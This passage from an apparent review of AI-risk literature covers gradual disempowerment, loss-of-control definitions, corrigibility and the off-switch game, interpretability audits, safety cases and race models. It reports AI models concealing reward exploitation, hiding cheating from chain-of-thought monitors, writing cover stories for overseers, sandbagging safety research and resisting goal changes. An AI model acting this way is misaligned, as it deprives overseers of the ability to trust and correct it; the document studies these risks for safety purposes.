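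People would give these agents more freedom gradually. At first they would check the work carefully, but after months without needing to correct anything, they would check less and then set vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign. Agents can do such tasks better if they can use a bank account or hire staff. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread furthest to be "selfish", meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Once AI systems design their successors, many generations could pass before people noticed the change.

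But selection doesn't always favour selfishness. People bred dogs to be obedient, and a company that finds its agent breaking the law may well replace it with a better-behaved one. Gray Swan's results suggest large differences between agents that buyers could act on. However, buyers can reject agents only for misconduct they discover, so their choices could favour agents that hide it well. Hendrycks presents his story as speculation, and he thinks that constraining AI systems and creating institutions that reward cooperation could counteract the pressure towards selfishness.

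### What losing control means

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. To be in control, people must be able to:

- choose their goals and change them;
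- find out what is happening, decide what to do and do it;
- muster enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keep the aims of those who work for them in line with their own.

By this definition, humanity was in control when scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, even while they remain formally in charge. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant answered routine questions quickly but did badly on unusual ones, and Klarna had to start hiring people again. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written.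 Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments, and none saw the problem. The slogan was reportedly added later without approval.

AI can also influence which goals people choose. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

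The definition is so broad that missing a train counts as losing control, and most such losses are temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, requiring that people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. Klarna could still hire people, but a society whose citizens had forgotten how to run its power stations and courts might be unable to return that work to humans.

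### Reasons to think people would stay in charge

Machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries without ending human rule. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. A calculator, for example, still needs someone who knows what to calculate. If AI can work that out too, people may have no other work to move to. In one economic model they adapt, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Good wages in the early years would therefore be a poor guide to what comes later.

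Humans could gradually lose control of society even if every AI system followed its instructions. Another objection is that shareholders and voters would still be human, and that the owners of aligned AI systems could order them to stop whenever things went wrong. But each owner commands only their own systems, and a company that told its AI to keep human staff could lose its customers to a competitor that didn't.

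This reply better explains how most people might lose power than how humans might lose dominance. If a few owners controlled obedient machines, humans would still be in charge. Humans would lose dominance only if the owners lost control too, perhaps because their businesses had become so fast and complicated that they approved whatever their AI advised. Kulveit and colleagues consider this plausible, but they have less evidence for it than for workers' loss of bargaining power.

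Property rights might protect people who no longer work, since anyone with enough shares in AI companies could live on the dividends. In response, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those landowners stayed rich, however, so their example is more a warning about losing influence than about becoming poor. People with few shares would depend on redistribution, and everyone would depend on a state willing to enforce their rights.

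In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the more basic objection that in scenarios like this one, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people organise, protest and change their minds about a technology, and governments sometimes decide not to use what engineers have invented. *Gradual Disempowerment* also has few concrete scenarios, as a reader complained in a comment on the paper's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

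Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and the calls for a slowdown in 2026 suggest that people do react. But resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries, because those that held back could fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

### Why obedient systems are not enough

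In the gradual scenario, people lose their influence even though alignment research succeeds. Preventing that would require work on institutions as well as on AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and how much of the economy it accounts for. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support human work. People might have their own AI delegates that argue for their interests as quickly as the systems they face. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees about the danger and knows of no good solution.

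### Whether people could be happy as pets

Carlsmith estimated a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but he was thinking of disempowerment imposed by AI systems. Some people can imagine a pleasant life under machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the idea of people being looked after like a "family pet".

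Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that living under a superintelligence would be a disaster however kind it was. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live as they wished only as long as it let them. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

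Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against a perfectly good God, who would have unlimited power over people and whom they could not remove. If domination is bad however kind the ruler, people should hope that no such God exists. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject part of the argument.

This is a good reply to believers, but others may accept the conclusion about God. The comparison also assumes that the ruler is good. God is good by definition in Luck's version, but engineers would have to make an AI good and could be wrong about whether they had succeeded. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with depending on a perfect ruler therefore has reason to worry about depending on an AI that nobody could correct.

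### Living with AI through trade

People and AI systems might instead live side by side, with neither ruling the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how law could make that possible. They model the relationship as a game in which humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

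| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking instead of 0, and if it doesn't, they get 5,000 instead of 3,000, so attacking is better for them either way. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

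Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time, and both sides would gain. A right not to be shut down would work less well, because it would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, and the AI would have little reason to trust people to respect that right.

In the table, attacking a peaceful partner would remain worthwhile unless trade added more than 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff. Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better to attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Trade can therefore make peace stable once both sides expect it, but it can't create that expectation by itself.

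Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even if AI were better at everything. An AI that produced $1,000 worth of research an hour would gain by paying a person $50 to tidy the laboratory, even if it could tidy faster itself. But if it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would give the job to the copy. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people. Their proposal is for systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side.

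Even if property rights for AI made an attack less likely, they could speed up the gradual loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, counters that AI will become a large part of the economy in any case. That may be true, but the law would still affect whether people or machines owned the wealth.

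### Those who would welcome successors

Some people think humans should eventually make way for AI. Chin and colleagues report that this view has gained support in recent years, and that some of its supporters explicitly oppose any human suffering in the process. Stewart (2024) rejects the view in *The human biological advantage over AI*, but also explains its appeal. If machines became better than people at science, art and government, holding them back could look like the selfishness of one species, especially one that has filled the world with injustice.

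Stewart answers that only creatures with a nervous system can feel pain and love, and so fully understand what their actions do to others. He asserts that no machine could feel these things but doesn't prove it, and people, who can feel them, have often been cruel. Still, anyone who welcomes AI successors needs to know whether they would have experiences. Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it.

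Nobody can yet tell whether machines would run the world better than people, which is a reason not to hand over control soon. If they would, waiting would delay the benefits. But people who keep control can still hand it over later, when they know more, and they may be unable to take it back once they do.

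## Careful research: what would have to be known first

To build a superintelligence and stay in charge, people would have to know how to give it acceptable goals and how to tell whether they had succeeded. They would also have to hold off on building it until they knew. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats these as three separate abilities: safety progress (developing new levels of AI capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger), and capability restraint (steering or stopping development when safety requires it).

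### The safety range

Carlsmith places each developer's capability frontier and safety range on a single scale of AI capability. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and use safely. If the frontier passes the end of the safety range, the developer has a system that it can't reliably control.

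Suppose, on an invented scale, that a company's best model stands at 60, its safety range ends at 70, and its next model will reach 80. Unless safety research extends the range to 80 in time, the company has to hold the next model back. Either way, it needs to know where its range ends. If its estimate could be wrong by 15 points in either direction, the range might end anywhere from 55 to 85, and even the present model could be unsafe. A cautious company would then have to stop at 55, although its real limit is 70. Poor risk evaluation therefore makes a cautious company give up capability it could have used safely. Even good evaluation is of little use to a company that isn't willing to stop.

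Every developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, so a careful company can suffer from a careless one's mistakes. The careful company may also take risks it would otherwise avoid because it fears a rival will get ahead. Cooperation helps with both problems. Developers who publish their safety methods extend each other's safety range, and a company can wait more easily if its rivals are waiting too.

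The picture is crude, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and a developer may have a safe method but not use it. OpenAI, for instance, hadn't switched on its monitoring system for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the technical problem is extremely hard, but he doesn't want researchers to accept only methods that would work in the worst case. People who insist on a proof of safety might neglect simpler measures that would be enough if the problem is only moderately hard. He would also settle for "costly non-failure", in which people keep control but give up some of the benefits of superintelligence.

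### Machines that only answer questions

One way to make a very capable system safer is to restrict it to answering questions and leave people to act on the answers. Bostrom discussed this kind of system, called an oracle, in *Superintelligence*.

An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts and ask it whether a bank will fail. If depositors read a forecast of failure, they may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle trained this way could learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed hiding a random selection of the answers from everyone and scoring the oracle only on those. A hidden answer can't influence anybody, so the training would no longer reward the oracle for influencing events. This removes one bad incentive, though it doesn't stop people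 from following bad advice.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a more detailed design called Scientist AI. One part of it would produce theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If several theories fitted the data, the system would not commit to a single one. It could therefore serve as a check on AI agents. If a theory with a 90% probability implied that an agent's next action was harmless, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implied that it would be disastrous, Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of disaster. Software could then block any action whose chance of disaster was above a limit of, say, one in a million.

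For this check to work, Scientist AI would have to predict the consequences of a plan at least as well as the agent that devised it. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this. The proposal would protect humans only if nobody built dangerous agents alongside it, so Carlsmith mentions, as one possible intermediate goal, a worldwide moratorium on autonomous general agents that would still allow more tool-like AI.

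### Machines that accept correction, or care about people

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are, learn about them from what people do, and act while still unsure.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, explains why such a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth –10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which plans are bad, the expected value is 6, because the owner will stop the plan if it would do harm. A machine with Russell's objective therefore has a reason to leave the off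 switch working.

The result depends on the machine staying uncertain and the owner being a good judge. If the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, deferring is worth 5, which is still better than the 2 from going ahead. But if the machine later becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5, so it should ignore the owner. A superintelligence would probably learn a great deal about people and have less and less reason to defer. That would do no harm if it had learned correctly, but if its developers had given it a faulty way of inferring preferences, it could be both confident and wrong. Also, nobody yet knows how to train a large neural network to have exactly Russell's objective.

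Hinton doubts that people can keep much smarter systems submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. A mother who loves her child doesn't want to stop loving it, and Bostrom's reasoning about why agents preserve their present goals implies that an AI that cared about people would resist attempts to make it stop caring.

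Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could do this. His proposal also leaves little room for error, because an AI that cared about people in a slightly wrong way would protect that flaw just as firmly. Mothers also overrule their babies, so if Hinton's plan worked, people might be safe, but they would no longer be dominant. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected at the same conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

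Carlsmith says that people may be reasonably nice by default, but they aren't especially willing to let others correct or modify them. He suspects that societies feel safe around individuals mainly because hardly anyone has a realistic chance to seize power, not because people have often turned such chances down. Giving a superintelligence a good person's character might therefore not be enough to make it safe.

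### Reading a machine's reasoning

All of these designs would be easier to trust if people could see how a system reached its decisions. Carlsmith describes several ways to make that possible in a later essay in the same series. One is interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Another is to build an agent from several networks that remain opaque but communicate in a form people can follow. A more radical option is to replace neural networks with a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

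Interpretability has had some success in tests. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was no smarter than the people studying it. Carlsmith warns that superhuman systems may use concepts people can't understand, and that some of what a network computes may have no simpler explanation.

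Developers have relied more on an easier method, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, as OpenAI's monitoring system does. But models can learn to leave things out of that reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often went on cheating without mentioning it.

By November 2026, relying on models' own accounts of their reasoning appeared to be failing on the strongest systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cites researchers who found that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This makes interpretability more important, since it doesn't depend on a model's account of what it is doing, but it also has to be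 good enough to work on its own.

### Whether people can learn from their mistakes

Developers have mostly corrected AI models by trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this stops working with the first system that could take over. Like Bostrom, he thinks people will get only one chance with that system.

Carlsmith considers "generalization without room for mistakes" the central difficulty. Developers want to know whether a system would refuse a real opportunity to take over. They can't safely give it a real opportunity to find out, and it might recognize a simulated one as fake. They have to train and test it where failure is harmless and hope that it behaves the same way where failure would do harm. The more capable a system is, the fewer harmless ways there are to test it. For example, even a long conversation with a system could be dangerous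 if it were manipulative enough.

MIRI also expects developers to have little time to learn from systems near human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Agents that work in the real world have improved over several years, which has given researchers many weaker systems to study.

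*Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back on a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano thought developers might reach human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and present systems make that look like a good guess. If so, researchers can start work on aligning such an AI before it exists. He also warned that people wouldn't necessarily learn how to align it while building it.

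People do sometimes get difficult things right at the first attempt that matters. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing. He also says he can be confident his best friend wouldn't kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance. And an AI system only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one that people can imagine. These comparisons are helpful up to a point. The Apollo programme rehearsed nearly every stage of the landing on earlier flights, and its engineers didn't have to worry that the thing they were testing might be deceiving them.

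His stronger argument is that AI behaviour is much easier to study than human behaviour. Researchers can put the same model through an enormous number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training affects the results. Psychologists can't do this with people. Such experiments could produce a theory of AI behaviour good enough to predict what a system would do in situations that nobody can safely test.

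Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes using trial and error to align AI systems of about human ability. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and examine it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. The essay argues that no model in this range of ability is likely to fool every method at once.

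Retraining and retesting until a model passes is risky, because the model that finally passes may be the one best at evading the tests. The risk depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the tests miss 1% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, developers will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of runs do, they will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes has about a 50% chance of being misaligned. *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that nobody knows how often training goes wrong, which makes the risk hard to estimate.

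The events of 2026 support both sides. Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident in detail, so developers could learn from them before any catastrophe. But learning also takes attention, and OpenAI didn't connect its early warnings in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res), dates the first warning to May.

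Even Anthropic accepts in its plan that trial and error will become less reliable with systems that reason far better than people, since they might get past tests in ways no human tester would think of. Its disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about what developers can achieve before that point. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the answer depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic looks good to him if its methods are equal to the problem, but he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

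### Having AI do the research

Many developers hope that AI will solve the problem for them. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company planned to run it on a huge amount of compute and use it to align stronger systems step by step. Anthropic's plan also relies on automated researchers to take over when trial and error begins to fail. These plans are attractive because people would only have to align a system they could still understand, and each generation would help align the next, slightly more capable one.

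Mistakes could build up, however. If each generation of systems had a 95% chance of passing the intended goals on to the next, and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of the goals surviving ten generations would be only about 60%. The researchers would have to become better at catching errors as the systems became more capable.

Part of this plan is already under way. Mowshowitz mentions Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work. Mills reports that a mathematician at the company used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the strongest models can do original research of the highest quality. But a proof is unusually easy to trust, because people or software can check it line by line without relying on whoever wrote it. Nobody has a comparable check for the claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligence obedient.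 People might have to judge such a claim by how convincing it sounds, and a capable AI could make a false one sound convincing.

A misaligned AI doing safety research might sabotage the work, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing less well than it could. It would be hardest to catch if it did slightly worse on many safety tasks, with no single failure bad enough to attract attention. An honest system could also do damage if it shared its developers' blind spots. People can reduce these risks by mixing in problems whose answers they already know, or by having several different models look for faults in each other's work. Research on AI control explores ways to get useful work from a system even if it is misaligned, by limiting what it can do and monitoring it closely. All of these measures become less reliable as the gap in ability between the AI and its checkers grows.

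According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders would prefer to halt AI development worldwide and then try to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human brains into computers, so that smarter people could work on alignment. Such people would start out with human motives, which are at least familiar. But nobody knows how to copy a brain, and the halt would have to last until somebody did. Carlsmith also would not assume that enhanced humans were safe if they had the same opportunities to take over that people fear giving AI.

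### How well developers can judge the risk now

Risk evaluation has made visible progress. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of similar risks with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

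The estimates have since become less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic also became less sure of its "low" rating for AI that automates research, because models now score too high on its best tests of that ability for the tests to measure improvement.

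In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

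The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In Carlsmith's terms, they judged that Anthropic's frontier was probably still within its safety range, but mostly because the frontier hadn't advanced very far, which becomes less true with each stronger model.

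METR had much more access for a second review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

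Later the same month, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

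These sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters than contented ones. Their accounts are also compatible with METR's conclusions, which concerned July's models. If limited capability was the main reason for calling those models safe, insiders have good reason to be less confident about stronger ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which matters because the route to takeover that Cotra described begins with agents working inside an AI company.

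### What a sufficient safety case would have to show

Operators of nuclear plants and other dangerous installations often have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk report is close to a safety case for AI. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have hidden from testers, that severe misalignment affecting most of their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by the misalignment it knows about. If severe misalignment were both widespread and undetected, Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work.

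A safety case for a superintelligence would have to assume that the system could take over if it tried, and show that it wouldn't try. In an essay on controlling AI motivations, Carlsmith suggests how such an argument might go. Developers would show that the system follows instructions wherever they can safely test it, and that it isn't pretending to be aligned. They would then have to show that its behaviour wouldn't change for any other reason when it had a real chance of gaining power, and that their instructions rule out seizing power. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the instructions, but expects the rest to require significant scientific progress.

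The case would also have to cover rare failures. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), RohanS estimates a 90% chance that today's systems already do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, RohanS estimates an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. RohanS still thinks the few remaining cases could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, replies that most of the danger comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals.

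If RohanS is right, testing alone could not settle the matter. Suppose a million copies of a system each had one real opportunity a day to do irreversible harm, and people wanted the chance of a disaster within a year to be below 1%. The copies would have 365 million opportunities a year, so they could misuse no more than about one in 36 billion. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 110 billion independent trials without a failure, and the system would have to be unable to tell the trials from reality. Most of the assurance would therefore have to come from understanding how the system works and from safeguards that hold even when it misbehaves.

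A case made for one model might not apply to the next. Anthropic acknowledges limitations in its own argument, including that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. To make a sufficient case, a developer would have to state how large an increase in capability the case covers and what evidence would lead the developer to withdraw it.

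Finally, someone other than the developer would need to see the evidence and be able to stop the project if the evidence fell short. METR has some of the necessary access but can't stop a project. Companies have also been reluctant to bind themselves. According to criticisms that Mowshowitz summarises, the current version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

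## Cooperation between rival companies and countries

A developer that stops on its own protects people only from the systems it would have built itself. In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, described two ways a developer can stop alone. A developer that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, but only until the others catch up. A developer can also drop out of the race and leave someone else to build the dangerous system, though it can still publish safety research for them to use.

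Leads in AI may be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty with commentary for MIRI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else carry on, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A careful developer may also keep going because it thinks it is the most likely to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and every developer can believe this at once.

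### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety rival teams would give up to be the first to build a powerful AI. In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* – *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 – *s*.

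Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 – *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a team to close by skimping on safety.

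Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se* more than losing to it, so the cut gains the team *dse*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *d* to the chance of disaster, at a cost of *d*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

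*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, the teams don't cut safety at all. Five bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with µ = 2 would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving their enmity would lower the risk to 20%.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know more. With µ = 2, they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
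|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

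There are exceptions. If skill matters less and enmity is mild, complete openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. For two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, openness lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Extra teams can also help if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

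Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge. Their finding that knowing rivals' progress can increase the danger complicates treaties, since inspectors can hardly check what a country is doing without learning how far it has got. They also acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The model's percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes a single race with a single winner, between teams that all know the true odds and can't make agreements. The model is mainly useful for explaining how teams can end up racing recklessly even though they would all prefer a safe race.

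### When it is worth holding back

Carlsmith argues that the danger of extinction can make competition over AI more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In his example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

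Suppose the country values a world order led by itself at 1, one led by its rival at *v*, a shared one halfway between at (1 + *v*)/2, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, or 0.45(1 + *v*), while rushing is worth 0.5. Holding back is therefore better if *v* is more than 1/9, so a government would have reason to rush alone only if it considered its rival's world order less than a ninth as good as its own.

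Rushing becomes the better choice if the rival rushes. Holding back is then worth 0.4*v*, while rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*v* if each side has an even chance of finishing first. The second value is higher for any *v* between 0 and 1.

| | Value to the country if *v* = 0.5 | Value if *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| It rushes, its rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
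| It holds back, its rival rushes | 0.2 | 0 |

When *v* is 0, the country is in a prisoner's dilemma and should rush no matter what its rival does. When *v* is 0.5, it is in a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Hunters will wait for the stag if they trust the others to stay, and otherwise will go after a hare.

In a stag hunt, a country can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will. With *v* at 0.5, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. With *v* at 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Imperfect inspections could therefore keep two moderately hostile countries from racing, but not two very hostile ones. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith points out, because a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat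 gives the rival a reason to rush.

All this assumes that both sides believe in the danger. A government that sees no risk would value rushing alone at 1. With *v* at 0.5, it would value both sides holding back and both sides rushing equally, at 0.75. It would rush whatever its rival did and gain nothing from signing an agreement. Its rival would then do better to rush too, no matter how worried it was.

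Now suppose the government thinks the risk is 10% whoever builds the system and zero if neither does. It has a reason to sign an agreement to hold back, because it would prefer both sides holding back (0.75) to both rushing (0.675). But it would do better still by cheating and rushing alone (0.9). On these assumptions, it would keep the agreement without monitoring only if it put the risk above 25%. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. That may be enough to get them to sign, but the agreement would then depend heavily on inspection and enforcement.

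### What inspectors could count

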